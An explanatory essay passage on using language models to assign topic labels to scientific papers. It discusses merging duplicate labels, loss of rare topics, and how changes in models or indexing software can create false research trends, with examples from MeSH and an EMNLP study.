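Merging synonyms after the papers are labelled still allows labels for new subjects. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) merged "LLM", "large language model" and "large language models" before comparing AI conferences. Those three labels clearly mean the same thing, but in most cases it is less clear whether labels should be merged.

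*Similar but Not Redundant* (Denley, Nicol and Chantler, 2026) examined 3,491 pairs of similar topics from patents and Australian court cases. GPT-4o used sample documents for each pair to classify only 596 pairs (17%) as duplicates. "Contract Interpretation Principles" and "Statutory Interpretation Principles" had a similarity of 0.893 but cover different areas of law. "Tax Assessment Objections" and "Taxation Objection Appeals" scored lower, at 0.861, but were duplicates.

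No similarity threshold separated duplicate pairs from distinct pairs well. The best threshold, 0.823, would have merged about 430 of the duplicates, along with about 640 pairs that GPT-4o classified as distinct. These figures rely on GPT-4o's classifications being correct, and its prompt included an instruction to keep topics separate unless they described the same thing. Even so, merging on similarity alone looks risky.

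Denley and colleagues also tested a method in which the model repeatedly picks the two most similar topics and must merge them. Each merger tends to produce a broader label, which then attracts more topics. In one case, "LIDAR and LADAR Systems" absorbed five other topics, including explosive detection, and became "Laser Targeting & Communication". Letting the model reject a merger prevented this but required about three times as many model calls.

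Cleaning up a list of topics can also remove rare ones, which in science might include new fields. When Pham and colleagues merged duplicates and dropped infrequent topics, their list of topics for bills shrank from 79 to 24. The removed topics included "Culture", which applied to only 23 of 32,661 bills.

Written definitions help keep a label's breadth and meaning stable. A definition of "migraine prevention" might cover any treatment meant to reduce attacks, with the bedtime study as an example and the phone study as a counterexample. Someone has to write these definitions and revise them as research changes, and they make every prompt longer. Adding more examples doesn't always help. When Pham and colleagues added three example topics to the original two, agreement with people's categories fell from 0.42 to 0.33 on the adjusted Rand index. Those examples mainly showed the model what a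 topic should look like, so the result is weak evidence about examples that mark a label's boundaries.

A person can also approve each new label before it joins the list. This is far less work than checking every paper if new labels are rare. But if one paper in a hundred produced a new label, a reviewer would still have 3,000 labels to consider in a collection of 300,000 papers. Reviewers also need to see some of the papers, since a label that sounds sensible can duplicate an existing topic or fit its papers badly.

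Another option is to use broader labels. According to the review *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025), models perform more steadily on broad fields than on fine distinctions. But labels can be stable because they are uninformative, and calling every paper "Science" would give perfect agreement. Stable labels can also be wrong, as *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) argues about older statistical methods. Smetana and Khazanovich's fairly consistent labels matched the researchers' first choice only about half the time.

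### Drift that looks like a change in science

Suppose researchers publish 100 migraine papers in 2025 and 100 more in 2026. The model used in 2025 labels 80 of them "migraine" and 20 "headache". In 2026, a new model labels 50 of that year's papers "migraine" and 50 "headache". A chart of the labels would show migraine research falling by more than a third, although only the model changed.

Relabelling the 2025 papers with the new model would show whether the decline came from the labels. If the new model also labels about 50 of those papers "migraine", it did. If it labels 80 of them that way, the 2026 papers probably are different.

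The order in which a system reads papers can also create false trends. If it builds its list of topics while reading from oldest to newest, the early papers shape the categories. It may then put papers on a new subject into an old category, so the old category seems to grow and the new subject goes unnoticed. Shuffling the papers so that the years are mixed avoids this.

Changes in labelling have distorted counts of medical papers, even with a controlled vocabulary such as MeSH. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* compared searches for neurosurgery papers by MeSH term alone with searches that also used keywords. The MeSH searches found 66% as many papers as the broader searches in 2015, but 45% as many in 2023. Someone using only the MeSH counts could have concluded that interest in neurosurgery was fading.

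The share fell most steeply in 2021 and 2022, when the National Library of Medicine was switching to software for labelling. According to *Filtering failure*, the software labelled 40% of the journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022. It could miss a paper's main subject. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* cites a study of people caring for those with vision impairment whose labels included no term for visual impairment. But the share had been falling since 2015, so automation can't be the whole explanation.

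Simple mistakes can have the same effect. *5335 days of Implementation Science* attributes a 2010 spike in its chart of research topics to an indexing error in PubMed and tells readers to ignore the spike.

In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out changes in naming as an explanation for trends in language technology. The "drift" in the title is change in the field itself. They took 4,488 papers from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of EMNLP, a large conference, and had a Qwen model list what each abstract said the paper contributed. Software grouped the contributions from all six years together and calculated the share of each year's papers in each group. The groups were named afterwards, so a change of name could not create a trend.

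Work on parsing (analysing the grammar of sentences) fell from 5.1% of papers to 0.1%, while work on AI agents rose more than tenfold. Karimov and colleagues checked whether their 15 main trends depended on their methods. A different model listed more contributions per paper (4.6 against 3.7), but all 15 trends went in the same direction. All 15 also held across 36 combinations of settings for the grouping software.

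Changing the model that produced the embeddings had a larger effect. With eight alternative models, the adjusted Rand index against the original grouping ranged from 0.37 to 0.75, which means many contributions changed groups. Still, seven of the eight preserved the direction of at least 13 trends, and the other preserved 11. This is a lenient test, especially for large trends such as the decline of parsing, because a trend could halve in size and still pass. The general shift from parsing to agents is therefore much more certain than any specific percentage.
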